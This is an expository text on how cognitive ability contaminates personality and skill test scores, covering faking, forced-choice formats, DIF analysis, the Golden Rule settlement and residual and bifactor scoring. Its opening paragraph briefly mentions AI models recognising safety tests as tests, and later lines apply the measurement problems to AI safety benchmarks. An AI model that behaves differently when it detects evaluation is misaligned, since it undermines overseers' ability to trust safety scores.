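The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the ability to work out what assessors want affects assessment scores over and above cognitive ability. If so, statistically removing g from a set of scores would still leave differences in how well people had guessed what was wanted. Part of the reason able people do well in assessments may even be that they are better at guessing this. AI models that recognize a safety test as a test raise a related problem.

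Klehe and colleagues also asked whether this skill is useful at work. They put 149 people through a simulated selection process with Big Five questionnaires and several exercises that imitated a manager's job. People whose answers fitted the ideal-employee factor tended to do better in the exercises. The ability to identify criteria partly explained this link, even after the researchers controlled for g and self-monitoring (how much people adjust their behavior to the situation).

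This may be why faking seems to reduce the criterion validity of personality tests so little among real applicants. Applicants who can tell what an employer wants on a questionnaire may also be able to tell what a boss or customer wants. Psychologists disagree about whether to call this a social skill or cheating.

However, the experiment doesn't quite show that the skill helps on the job. The exercises were also assessments, so people who were good at guessing what assessors wanted had an advantage in both parts of the study. The advantage might be smaller in an ordinary job, where the boss can tell employees what is expected of them.

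### Forced-choice items

Some employers try to correct scores for faking, using a separate scale of socially desirable answers, but developers can also try to make faking harder. In a forced-choice item, the test taker reads two or more statements and picks the one that describes them best. An applicant might have to choose between "I always meet deadlines" and "I stay calm when others panic", whereas on an ordinary questionnaire they could agree strongly with both.

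If the statements are equally flattering, an applicant can't fake just by picking the one that sounds better, but can still fake by working out which quality matters more for the job. The format therefore makes faking harder by making it require more reasoning, which may favor able applicants.

Christiansen and colleagues reported a link between ability and forced-choice scores in 2005. The next year, Vasilopoulos and colleagues compared forced-choice and ordinary single-statement versions of conscientiousness and openness scales, with people answering either honestly or as applicants. Scores were related to ability only when people answered the forced-choice version as applicants.

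Ability starts to affect scores on a forced-choice personality questionnaire when people look for the answer that will get them the job. People who answer honestly only have to decide which statement fits them better, so the format alone does not turn the questionnaire into an ability test. Warnings can likewise reduce faking while introducing a correlation between scores and ability.

Schilling and colleagues' meta-analysis supports this for conscientiousness but not for the other traits. In selection settings, conscientiousness correlated .31 with ability on forced-choice tests and .12 on single-statement tests. Conscientiousness is probably the easiest trait for an able applicant to favor, since almost every employer wants it.

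For emotional stability, the forced-choice figure was lower (.09 compared with .18). Most of the difference comes from the statistical corrections, which the researchers could apply only partially to forced-choice tests. Before correction, the two figures were .07 and .10. For conscientiousness, the uncorrected figures still differ clearly, at .17 and .07. The forced-choice results for each trait come from only three to seven samples and at most 1,375 people, so even the finding for conscientiousness needs more evidence.

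Forced-choice tests are also harder to score. The simplest method gives a point to the trait whose statement the applicant chooses. If every item works this way, everyone gets the same total, so nobody can score high on every trait. An applicant who is extremely punctual and calm may get the same scores as someone who is only moderately punctual and calm.

Newer scoring methods use item response theory (IRT), a family of models that calculate the probability of a particular answer from a person's level on a trait and the properties of the item. The model estimates a person's level on each trait from the whole pattern of their choices, so that employers can compare applicants.

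Results with these methods conflict. *Though Forced, Still Valid* compared forced-choice and single-statement measures, both scored with IRT models. They were about equally reliable and predicted relevant outcomes about equally well. But in *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures*, Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019) scored forced-choice tests in two ways and correlated the scores with job performance. The average corrected correlation was .38 with classical scoring and .00 with Thurstonian IRT.

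Fisher and colleagues' 11 samples had only 613 people in total, so the .38 is imprecise, but so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two studies used different IRT models, so a poor result for one model does not discredit the other. According to HumRRO, an American research organization, earlier research shows that forced-choice tests tend to predict better than agree-disagree questionnaires, but that advantage evidently depends on how the tests are scored.

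Better scoring cannot keep ability out of the answers. If an applicant chooses "I always meet deadlines" because the job advertisement emphasized reliability, a standard scoring model counts the choice as evidence of conscientiousness, just as it would an honest answer.

### When less ability means worse prediction

Changing the instructions and using video both reduced the share of ability in scores without making the tests worse at predicting their intended outcomes. This won't always be possible, because part of a test's predictive power may come from ability.

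In Lievens and Sackett's study, the written test's usefulness depended on the outcome being predicted. It was nearly useless for predicting scores in interpersonal courses, but it explained an extra 1 percent of the variance in overall grades beyond what the exam's cognitive tests explained. The written test may have measured some reading skill that those tests missed, and reading skill is useful in most courses. If so, a developer who removed reading skill from the score to get a purer measure of interpersonal skill would have predicted overall grades slightly less well.

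Vasilopoulos and colleagues concluded that, among applicants, controlling for ability can reduce how much forced-choice scales add to prediction. Suppose a forced-choice conscientiousness score correlates .25 with job performance. Suppose also that it correlates .31 with ability, as in Schilling and colleagues' meta-analysis, and that ability correlates .31 with performance, as in Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimate. If the score were unrelated to ability, it would explain 6.3 percent of the variance in performance beyond what ability explains. Because it overlaps with ability, it adds only 2.6 percent.

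Whether the developer should remove ability from such a score depends on what other tests the employer uses. Removing it would lower the score's correlation with performance from .25 to .16, so an employer with no ability test would predict performance less accurately. An employer who already has an ability test would lose nothing, because the best combination of the two scores predicts performance equally well either way.

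## Screening items with differential item functioning analysis

Besides changing a test's instructions or format, a test builder can drop the individual items that depend most on ability. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis finds items that one group passes more often than another, even among people with similar total scores. Psychologists developed it to check whether ability tests treat women and ethnic minorities fairly, and the standard version leaves ability in the test. Even a version meant to remove ability will find nothing if every item depends on ability to the same extent.

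### Unfair questions and real differences

*Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) traces DIF analysis to research in the 1960s and 1970s on what psychologists then called item bias. Suppose 70 of 100 men but only 50 of 100 women pass a question on a mathematics test. The men in this sample may know more mathematics. If 75 of the men and 25 of the women have high total scores, and 80 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers of either sex pass the question, the pass rates will be 70 and 50 percent. The question then works the same way for equally skilled men and women, and the gap reflects a real difference in skill, which psychologists call impact.

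The men and women may instead be equally good at mathematics, but the question is about a baseball game and more of the men know the rules. Women will then do worse on it than men with the same total score, which is DIF. The overall pass rates could again be 70 and 50 percent, so a researcher has to compare people of equal skill to tell DIF from impact.

A question can show DIF and still be fair. Some questions on the College Board's science achievement tests required mathematics, and these could be unusually hard for women, who on average took fewer advanced mathematics courses. The test's builders avoided such questions where possible but kept them where the test was supposed to cover the skill. Because DIF does not prove unfairness, Paul Holland and Howard Wainer, who edited a standard book on the subject in 1993, preferred the neutral term DIF to "item bias". Someone still has to read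 the question and decide whether the extra skill belongs in the test.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The most familiar way to detect DIF comes from medical statistics. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of the causes of disease, and Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to test items in 1988. Lin and Steedle, in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, set out the calculation, which has four steps:

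1. Choose a matching variable, usually the total score, and sort people into strata with similar scores.
2. Within each stratum, count how many people in each group pass and fail the item. The group whose treatment is in question is the focal group, and the other is the reference group.
3. Compare the two groups' odds of passing (passes divided by failures) in each stratum, and combine the results into one odds ratio.
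4. Test whether that ratio differs from 1 by more than chance would explain.

The formula for the combined odds ratio is:

α = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T)

In each stratum, A and B are the numbers of people in the reference group who pass and fail, C and D are the corresponding numbers for the focal group, and T is the total. The sums run over all strata. An odds ratio of 1 means no DIF.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest American test developer, converts the odds ratio to the "delta" scale it uses for the difficulty of questions:

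delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

A negative delta means that the item is harder for the focal group than for equally able members of the reference group. Testing companies then sort items into three classes:

- A (negligible): delta is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0.
- B (slight to moderate): everything between A and C.
- C (moderate to large): delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.

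The same arithmetic works when the groups differ in ability. In the invented example below, 200 people take a test of tact, and "passing" an item means choosing the tactful answer. The researcher matches people on their total tact score and compares those of high ability (the reference group) with those of low ability (the focal group).

| Tact score | Ability | Pass | Fail | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
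| Lower | High | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Lower | Low | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Higher | High | 40 | 10 | 4.00 |
| Higher | Low | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |

For the lower stratum, A × D / T is 30 × 30 / 100, or 9, and B × C / T is 20 × 20 / 100, or 4. For the higher stratum, the figures are 8 and 3. The combined odds ratio is therefore (9 + 8) / (4 + 3), or 2.43. At the same level of tact, people of high ability have nearly two and a half times the odds of passing the item. Delta is −2.35 × 0.887, or about −2.1.

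The result is statistically significant (the Mantel-Haenszel chi-squared statistic is 7.8, above the 3.84 threshold for the usual 5 percent level). But the item belongs in class B, because with 200 people the margin of error is too wide to be confident that the true delta is larger than 1 in size. If 400 people had answered in the same proportions, the item would be in class C.

A real analysis would need more than two strata (Lin and Steedle used ten), because people of high ability within the "lower" stratum might also be more tactful. The item would then appear to have DIF even though it measured only tact.

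### Logistic regression and cleaner matching scores

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines all strata into one odds ratio, so it can miss an item that favors one group among low scorers and the other group among high scorers. Logistic regression can detect both patterns. For the tact test, the equation would be:

ln(odds of passing) = b₀ + b₁ × tact + b₂ × ability + b₃ × tact × ability

If b₂ differs from zero, ability affects the answer among people with the same level of tact. If b₃ also differs from zero, the effect of ability changes with the level of tact. This method is convenient for studying ability because it can use people's actual ability scores, whereas the Mantel-Haenszel procedure requires the researcher to divide people into ability groups.

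Both methods depend on the matching score. If several items have DIF and count toward the total, people with the same total are not really equal on the trait. Researchers often "purify" the score by removing the items that show DIF, recalculating the total, and running the analysis again. They can also match people only on anchor items, which they have reason to think are free of DIF. Tennant and Pallant (2007), in *DIF matters*, combined the two approaches by removing the items with DIF and then using the best few remaining items as anchors.

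Scott's (2014) dissertation, *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis*, used simulated answers in which up to 20 percent of items had DIF. Three detection methods, including Mantel-Haenszel, generally did worse as more of those items were included in the matching score. Scott also tried a program that automatically divides a test into suspect items and items fit for matching. It put items with consistent DIF on the suspect list only slightly more often than on the matching list.

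### Treating ability as the group

A fairness analysis matches people on ability, so it cannot detect how much an item depends on ability. Suppose a psychologist builds a test of tact, matches people on g, and drops the items that favor men or women. The resulting test may depend on g as much as before. To find the items that depend on g, the psychologist has to match people on tact and compare groups with high and low g, as in the worked example.

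Differential item functioning analysis should flag only items that ability affects in some way other than through the trait being measured, such as an item with a difficult word in it. The aim is not a zero correlation with ability. If able people really are more curious, they should agree more often with every item about curiosity, and an analysis that matches people on curiosity won't flag the items for that difference.

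Waiyavutti, Johnson and Deary (2012), in *Do personality scale items function differently in people with high and low IQ?*, applied this reversed analysis to two Big Five questionnaires. From a Scottish cohort born in 1936, they formed a lower and a higher ability group of 320 people each, with average IQs 21 points apart, and compared the groups using item response theory models. The items on all five scales worked the same way in both groups. Fradera (2012), in *IQ, Personality, and understanding test design*, points out that the groups differed in their average scores for openness and emotional stability. Since the items worked the same way, the researchers concluded that these were real differences in personality.

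Amy DuVernet and colleagues reached a less reassuring result in *General Mental Ability as a Source of Differential Functioning in Personality Scales* (2014). They analyzed answers to four personality scales from a large sample of job applicants. Items worked differently between groups far apart in ability, but there was little sign of this between groups with similar ability. They found the same pattern in a second sample that took a different ability test.

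According to DuVernet's (2014) summary in *Does Mental Ability Affect Question Interpretation on Personality Tests?*, most of the items were not a problem, but every negatively keyed (reversed) item was, including "I shirk my duties". A respondent has to know what "shirk" means and then work out that a dutiful person should disagree.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Unlike the Scottish volunteers, the applicants were competing for a job and so had a reason to fake, and more able applicants may fake better. DuVernet and colleagues favor a simpler explanation, that people differ in how well they process the questions. The Scottish groups were also fairly small for this kind of analysis, so it could have missed modest amounts of DIF.

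Questionnaires need negatively keyed items to offset the habit of agreeing with everything, which is more common among people of lower ability. Dropping every item that showed DIF in the applicants' data would remove that protection, so the screening could itself make scores depend on ability in a new way.

Ability may also affect how answers to different items relate to each other, which an analysis of one item at a time can miss. Among 8,643 British fifty-year-olds, those with medium or high ability at age 11 showed a consistent order in which items of a well-being questionnaire were easiest to endorse. Among those with low childhood ability, the order was not consistent enough to meet the usual standard. It is less clear whether questionnaires are more reliable among able people. In data from 6,038 people, reliability rose with verbal intelligence, but the effect disappeared when researchers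 kept only sets of items that measured a single factor at every level of intelligence.

Psychologists have seldom used DIF analysis this way. Checks by sex and ethnicity are standard in many testing programs, as Wu and colleagues note, but checks by ability remain a research topic. The two main studies examined finished questionnaires. DuVernet and colleagues proposed running the check during scale development, which would be more useful because developers could still rewrite the items. Integrity tests and most Big Five scales have near-zero correlations with g, much more because of the content of their items than because of this kind of screening.

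### Small amounts of ability add up

An item can depend so little on ability that nobody would think of removing it, yet forty such items can produce a score that depends on ability a good deal. Take a questionnaire with 40 items, each with a loading of .4 on the trait it should measure and .2 on ability, where the trait and ability are uncorrelated. Ability explains only 4 percent of the variance in each item (.2 squared). If every score has a standard deviation of 1, an item score is:

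item = .4 × trait + .2 × ability + remainder

The remainder is everything specific to that item, including random error, and its variance is 1 − .16 − .04, or .80. Adding up 40 items gives:

total = 16 × trait + 8 × ability + 40 remainders

The remainders are unrelated to one another, so they partly cancel out, and their variances simply add. But the trait and ability are the same in every item, so their contributions accumulate. The variance of the total is:

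16² + 8² + 40 × .80 = 256 + 64 + 32 = 352

The correlation between the total and ability is 8 divided by the square root of 352, or .43. Ability therefore explains 18 percent of the variance in the total, compared with 4 percent for each item. Adding more items of the same kind raises the correlation slightly, toward a limit of .45. The questionnaire would still have a reliability of .91, which is excellent by the usual standard, because reliability reflects consistent differences in ability as well as in the trait.

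### When the matching score has the same problem

DIF analysis would find nothing wrong with this questionnaire. Suppose two people have the same total score, but one is a standard deviation higher in ability. The extra ability adds 8 points to that person's total, so their trait level must be half a standard deviation lower to offset it (16 × .5 = 8). On each item, their higher ability raises the expected score by .2 and their lower trait level reduces it by .4 × .5, which is also .2. The two people therefore have the same expected score on every item. An AI safety benchmark would pass this screening for the same reason if capability raised scores equally on every prompt.

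Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, made the same objection to DIF methods in fairness research. The methods compare each item with the rest of the test, so they can only detect items that are more or less biased than average. Removing those items makes a test "more homogeneous with regard to bias", but the average bias may hardly change.

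When items differ in how much they depend on ability, the dependence is easier to detect but still hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of the 40 items load .4 on ability and the other 20 do not depend on it at all. The total still contains 8 parts ability to 16 parts trait. Among people with the same total, those a standard deviation higher in ability will score .2 higher on the items that depend on ability and .2 lower on the rest. Half the items will therefore seem to favor more able people, and half will seem to favor less able people by the same amount. The builder cannot tell from the analysis which half is independent of ability.

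Tennant and Pallant produced a small version of this in a simulation with a five-item scale. They made two items favor men, and one of the unaltered items then appeared to favor women. The false result disappeared when they removed the two altered items, but they knew in advance which items those were.

Ordinary item selection can strengthen a test's correlation with ability. Test builders prefer items that correlate highly with the total score, because these make a test more reliable. In the example with 20 clean and 20 contaminated items, the clean items correlate .39 with the total and the contaminated ones .55. A builder who kept the 20 items with the highest correlations would keep only contaminated items, and the test's correlation with ability would rise from .43 to .67. Shapiro and colleagues describe the same process with racial bias, where each new version of a test could become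 more biased than the last.

Builders can avoid this problem by matching people on something other than the questionnaire's own total, such as ratings by people who know them well or a record of what they have done. Anchor items also work, provided the builder has outside evidence that ability does not affect answers to them. However, good external measures of personality are scarce, and a builder who had an accurate and practical one might not need the questionnaire. Matching on a poor measure leaves the matched people unequal on the trait.

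This limits the Scottish study, because Waiyavutti and her coauthors estimated people's traits from the same questionnaires they were checking. They have good evidence that no item depended on ability much more than the others on its scale, but their method could not rule out an influence shared by all the items. The near-zero correlations between most Big Five traits and g are better evidence against a large shared influence.

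### How much screening changes the scores

Developers of large ability tests find little DIF to remove. Lin and Steedle examined 10,204 new questions tried out for the ACT, an American college admission test, in 2019 and 2020. About 94 percent were in class A when they compared men with women or white students with minority students. Expert reviewers almost never found a reason for the DIF in the remaining questions, which included mathematics problems with only numbers and symbols. In a simulation where no item had real DIF, the procedure still put up to 4 percent of items in class B or C, so many of the ACT questions it flagged probably had no real DIF either.

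A rough calculation suggests why removing such questions would barely affect the gap between two groups' scores. Suppose 6 percent of the questions on a 60-question test, or about four, have DIF. If all four work against the same group with a delta of 1.5, and 60 percent of the other group pass each one, about 44 percent of equally able people in the disadvantaged group will pass. They lose an average of 0.16 of a point per question, or about 0.6 points out of 60. In practice, some questions favor one group and some the other, so the net effect is usually smaller.

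Li and Zumbo (2009) support this with simulations in *Impact of Differential Item Functioning on Subsequent Statistical Conclusions*. They created two groups of equal ability and tested whether their average scores on a 38-item test differed. By chance alone, 5 percent of the comparisons should be significant. One item with DIF made little difference unless both the DIF and the groups were large, in which case there were somewhat too many false positives. When 16 items all favored the same group, there were too many false positives at every sample size they tried.

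The share of items affected also matters for individual scores. Tennant and Pallant counted how many people's estimated scores changed by more than half a logit, a unit that item response models use for trait levels. With two items favoring men, scores changed that much for under 1 percent of people on a 20-item scale, 4 percent on a 10-item scale, and 39 percent on a 5-item scale. When one item favored men and another favored women equally, nobody's score changed that much. Personality scales often have only about ten items, so one or two flawed items can distort scores more than they would on a long ability test.

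### The Golden Rule settlement

A legal settlement in Illinois led to a more drastic kind of screening. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the state's licensing exam for insurance agents sued the state's insurance director and ETS, which had written the exam. They alleged that the exam discriminated against Black candidates and had little to do with the job. The parties settled in November 1984, just before trial. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported that Golden Rule called the agreement "precedent-setting", while an ETS spokeswoman said it had "zero legal significance".

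For seven years, ETS had to prefer questions that at least 40 percent of both Black and white candidates answered correctly and on which the two groups' pass rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Within each topic, it had to use the questions with the smallest gaps first. It could use other questions only when the preferred ones ran out.

This rule compares raw pass rates without matching people on what they know, so it cannot distinguish DIF from a real difference in knowledge. The mathematics question and the tact item described earlier each had pass rates of 70 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other. With enough test takers, the rule would have put both on the list of last resort, although only one of them had DIF.

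In 1987 the psychologists Robert Linn and Fritz Drasgow criticized the settlement because the groups might really differ in what the exam measured. If they do, a question that sharply separates people who understand insurance from people who don't will also show a large gap between the groups, while a vague question that everyone partly guesses will show a small one. Favoring questions with small gaps could therefore fill the exam with poor questions. That same year ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, published his second thoughts about the settlement.

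Shapiro and colleagues defended it. They were not neutral, since Martin Shapiro had been Golden Rule's consultant and the other two were partners in the law firm that represented the company. They saw no sense in using a question with a large gap if an equally good question on the same topic had a small one. They also reported that Black candidates' pass rates rose significantly between 1985, before the new exams, and 1987, the first year candidates took only the new versions. The comparison controlled for education, and white candidates' pass rates did not change significantly.

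That improvement did not last. Pearson's *2025 Candidate Performance Report* (2026), by the company that now reports on the exam for the state, gives pass rates for every year since 1985. These are some of the figures for the general part of the two main exams:

| Year | Life insurance: Black | Life insurance: white | Gap | Accident and health: Black | Accident and health: white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
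| 1985 | 67% | 88% | 21 | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 1987 | 74% | 91% | 17 | 60% | 82% | 22 |
| 1988 | 69% | 90% | 21 | 54% | 82% | 28 |
| 1991 | 76% | 90% | 14 | 61% | 86% | 25 |
| 1996 | 66% | 89% | 23 | 51% | 83% | 32 |
| 2025 | 57% | 68% | 11 | 51% | 64% | 13 |

On the life insurance exam, the gap had returned to its original size by 1988, a year after the improvement that Shapiro and colleagues reported. It was smaller in 1991, as the seven years ended, and larger again in 1996. The gaps are much smaller now, but mainly because white candidates' pass rates have fallen. Changes in who takes the exam, what it covers and how hard it is could account for much of this, so the table can't isolate the rule's effect.

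The results for individual questions are also mixed. Shapiro and colleagues illustrated the effect by comparing one older version of the life insurance exam, where the average gap per question was 10.1 percentage points, with one new version, where it was 6.8. But two other new versions in their data had average gaps of about 10 points, no better than the older version.

There was no sign that the new exams contained worse questions. Individual questions correlated with the total score about as well as before, and ETS agreed that quality had not suffered. But this was a weak test of the critics' prediction. Shapiro and colleagues complained that ETS gave the rule a lower priority than its usual standards, which included a minimum correlation with the total score. Those standards would have kept out the poor questions that the critics feared.

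ETS researchers tried a similar method in two experimental sections of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. In 1987 they reported that choosing questions with small gaps reduced the difference between Black and white test takers' scores. With enough questions to choose from, the sections could still cover the same content at the same average difficulty, but the mix of easy and hard questions changed. The researchers were somewhat negative about using the method.

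These results don't show whether the scores became better or worse at predicting performance. This is especially hard to check for licensing exams, because people who fail never do the job. A smaller gap could mean that the exam had lost some irrelevant difficulty, or that it had become less sensitive to what candidates knew.

A builder who wants a personality test that is independent of ability could borrow the Golden Rule method and choose the items on which people of high and low ability differ least. Unlike DIF analysis, this does not rely on a contaminated matching score. In the example with 20 clean and 20 contaminated items, this would select the clean ones, and the correlation with ability would fall from .43 to zero. The method suits tests of honesty at work better than tests of openness, which would lose their items about ideas. It cannot help when every item on a questionnaire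 loads .2 on ability, because there are no better items to choose. The builder would then have to write new items or adjust the finished scores.

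## Removing ability by scoring and statistics

A test builder who can't find or write items unaffected by ability can still adjust the scores after the test. The simplest adjustment is to measure ability separately and subtract its influence. Other methods split a score into general and specific factors, correct it with a second scale that detects self-flattering answers, or calculate separate scores for skill and bias from the same answers.

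### Residual scores

A residual score is what is left of a score after subtracting the part that another measure predicts. Suppose a test of tact correlates .60 with an ability test, and both scores are in standard deviations above or below the average. The predicted tact score is then .60 times the ability score. Someone who scores 1.5 on ability has a predicted tact score of .9, so if they score 1.2 on tact, their residual score is .3.

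Among the people used to calculate the prediction, residual scores have a correlation of exactly zero with the ability test. But the ability test contains random error, so they still correlate with ability itself. To see how much, let r be the correlation between the original score and true ability, and k the reliability of the ability test. The ability test correlates √k with true ability, and therefore r√k with the score. With all scores in standard deviations, the residual is:

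residual = score − r√k × ability test

The covariance of the residual with true ability is r − r√k × √k, or r(1 − k), and its variance is 1 − r²k. Dividing the covariance by the residual's standard deviation gives the leftover correlation:

r(leftover) = r(1 − k) / √(1 − r²k)

If the original score correlates .80 with ability and the ability test has a reliability of .80, this is .16 divided by .70, or .23. Ability explained 64 percent of the variance in the original score and still explains 5 percent of the variance in the residual. The table gives the leftover correlation for other values:

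| Original correlation with ability | Ability test reliability .50 | Reliability .80 | Reliability .95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .15 | .06 | .02 |
| .50 | .27 | .11 | .03 |
| .80 | .49 | .23 | .06 |

Residual scores will have zero correlation with the ability test used to compute them, however bad that test is, so a builder needs a second ability test to detect the problem. In the example with .80 for both values, a second test of the same reliability would correlate about .20 with the residual scores.

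High reliability isn't enough either, because a reliable test may be a poor measure of g. A vocabulary test could have a reliability of .90 but load only .70 on g. If the test and the original score have only g in common, the formula still works with the squared loading (.49) in place of k. A score that correlated .80 with g before the adjustment would again correlate about .49 with g afterward. The same arithmetic applies to safety scores that researchers adjust for an AI model's capability.

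Subtraction also makes scores less reliable, because it removes reliable variance and adds the ability test's random error. If two tests each have a reliability of .80 and correlate .60, the variance of the residual is 1 − .36, or .64. Its error variance is .20 from the original test plus .36 × .20 from the ability test, or .272. Error therefore makes up 42.5 percent of the variance, so the residual's reliability is only about .58.

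Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, give a formula that produces a higher figure, .69, because it leaves out the ability test's error. This is how consistent the residual scores would be if people retook the original test but kept their old ability scores. If people retook both tests, the right figure would be .58. The gap grows as the correlation between the tests rises. At a correlation of .75, the 2006 formula gives .54, while the calculation that includes the ability test's error gives .29.

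### False findings after controlling for ability

Because some ability is left over, a test can seem to predict an outcome independently of ability when it does not. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 summer days on which temperature was the only link between the two. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the .49 correlation between sales and deaths, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, left a correlation of .33. They found a false link like this in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions.

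They also calculated how often researchers would wrongly conclude that a test adds something to prediction. The rate should be 5 percent.

| People in the study | Correlations of the control with the test and the outcome | False findings, reliability .40 | False findings, reliability .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | .6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | .5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | .4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | .3 | 48% | 16% |
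| 30,000 | .2 | 76% | 25% |

Larger samples make researchers more likely to mistake the leftover correlation for a contribution from the new test, even though larger samples usually protect against false findings. The correlation is not caused by sampling error, so a larger study is more likely to detect it.

Research on emotional intelligence tests could easily contain this mistake. Suppose such a test correlates .80 with g and is related to job performance only through g, which correlates .50 with performance. If the employer's ability test has a reliability of .80, the emotional intelligence test will seem to explain another 1.3 percent of the variance in performance, because the two tests together measure g better than the ability test alone. That is more than the 0.2 to 0.4 percent that meta-analyses found for job performance, and not far below the 1.7 percent for grades. Gains this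 small are convincing only if researchers have corrected for measurement error in the ability tests.

Two tests can measure the same attribute even if each predicts an outcome while controlling for the other. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two tests of exactly the same attribute, each with a reliability of .80, where the attribute correlates .50 with the outcome. They calculated that with 300 people, both tests will appear to make their own contribution more than 65 percent of the time.

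They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the relationships between the underlying attributes while allowing for error in each measure. To demonstrate, they reanalyzed data from 604 adults who had taken two personality questionnaires. One measured the Big Five. The other, the HEXACO, has its own versions of those traits and adds a sixth, honesty-humility. With ordinary regression, the two questionnaires' scores for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behavior, although each pair of scores is supposed to measure the same trait. With structural models, these separate contributions almost vanished, but honesty-humility still predicted some behavior beyond the Big Five.

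Structural models need several items or tests for each attribute, or an assumed reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of assumed reliabilities to see whether the conclusion changes. These models are more useful to researchers than to employers, because a better estimate of how two attributes are related in a population doesn't give an accurate residual score for one applicant.

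### What a residual score measures

Even with a perfect ability test, a residual score can be hard to interpret. Suppose two applicants take the tact test that correlates .60 with ability. One scores 2 on ability and 1 on tact, for a residual of −.2. The other scores −1 on ability and −.2 on tact, for a residual of .4. The second applicant has the higher residual, although the first is considerably more tactful. The residual measures how tactful people are for their level of ability, which is rarely what an employer wants to know.

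The more a score correlates with ability, the more subtracting ability changes it. A score that correlates .10 with ability correlates .995 with its own residual, so subtracting ability from most Big Five traits would change almost nothing. If a score correlates .80 with ability, its correlation with the residual falls to .60, and the residual is in large part a different measure.

Lynam and colleagues show how different a residual can be from the original score, using data from prison inmates. They used the same method to separate two kinds of aggression rather than to remove ability. Of 696 men, 332 answered questions about proactive aggression (using force to get something) and reactive aggression (lashing out when provoked). The two scores correlated .80. The researchers then compared how each score was related to 14 other traits, using an index on which 1 means an identical pattern.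 The original scores had almost identical patterns (.98), but after the researchers removed from each score what it shared with the other, the patterns had almost nothing in common (.02). The pattern for the proactive residual did not much resemble the pattern for the original proactive score either (.41). For example, proactive aggression was related to coldheartedness only after the adjustment.

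A residual score measures an attribute that nobody wrote items for, so researchers can't find out what it is by reading the questionnaire. Lynam and colleagues advise them to report results for both the original and the residual scores, and not to pick from each the findings that suit their theory. *Perils of partialing redux* (2017) raises the same problem for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which overlap heavily.

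Subtraction can also remove part of the trait itself. If curiosity leads people to learn more, then removing knowledge from a curiosity score removes one of curiosity's effects. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues more generally that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest may introduce bias instead of removing it. The builder therefore needs a theory of why the score and ability are correlated before deciding whether to subtract.

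Subtraction helps in some cases where the theory is clear. In 1941 Paul Horst described a mechanical ability test used to predict pilots' performance. Candidates needed verbal skill to read the directions, but verbal skill had little to do with flying. Taking verbal ability into account improved the prediction. With invented figures, suppose the mechanical test correlates .30 with performance and .50 with verbal ability, and verbal ability doesn't correlate with performance. The residual mechanical score then correlates .30 / √(1 − .25), or .35, with performance. If verbal ability did help pilots fly, removing it could make the prediction worse.

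### Bifactor scores

A bifactor model can show how much of a score would remain without the general factor. Daniel Simonet and colleagues used one on the Geneva Emotional Competence Test in *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence?* They gave the test to 821 students, along with a short fluid intelligence test in which people complete abstract patterns.

The Geneva test uses video clips to measure how well people recognize emotions, and work situations for the rest. It also separates two skills that other tests combine, regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's. The last column below shows what share of the variance in each score is both reliable and independent of the general factor:

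| Part of the test | Correlation with fluid intelligence | Reliable variance beyond the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emotions | .33 | 22% |
| Understanding emotions | .29 | 18% |
| Managing others' emotions | .26 | 40% |
| Regulating one's own emotions | −.03 | 77% |

The last two percentages look like misprints, because they match the figures for another statistic in the same table. The published loadings imply about 30 percent for managing and 72 percent for regulating. With either set of figures, only emotion regulation has enough reliable variance of its own to be worth scoring separately, as the researchers also concluded.

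At 18 percent for understanding emotions, the score is a very poor measure of any specific skill at understanding emotions. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an estimate of that skill from the score would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 27 points in each direction.

Emotion regulation did well because it depended so little on ability that there was almost nothing to remove. It correlated −.30 with neuroticism, so it may partly measure how people tend to react rather than how well they can reason about emotions. Simonet and colleagues suggest testing this by asking people what they "should" do in each situation and seeing whether the scores then depend more on ability. Once the researchers controlled for the Big Five as well as fluid intelligence, emotion regulation no longer clearly predicted any measure of well-being, though it still had a small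 relationship with students' emotional engagement in their studies (a coefficient of .12).

The general factor in this study is not quite g, because the researchers used only one ability test, and three parts of the emotional test loaded on the factor at least as strongly as the ability test did. Removing this factor therefore also removes whatever those three parts share, which could include emotional intelligence itself. When the researchers let the fluid intelligence test alone define the general factor in another model, the emotional parts kept more variance of their own and still correlated .27 to .53 with one another. The narrow factors were better defined than before, but most still fell short of the usual standard for a measure that would replicate in new samples.

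### Correction scales

Some questionnaires include an extra scale for detecting people who make themselves look good. Test builders designed these scales to remove the effect of faking. Faking is one way that ability affects personality scores, so a correction that worked would also remove some of the effect of ability.

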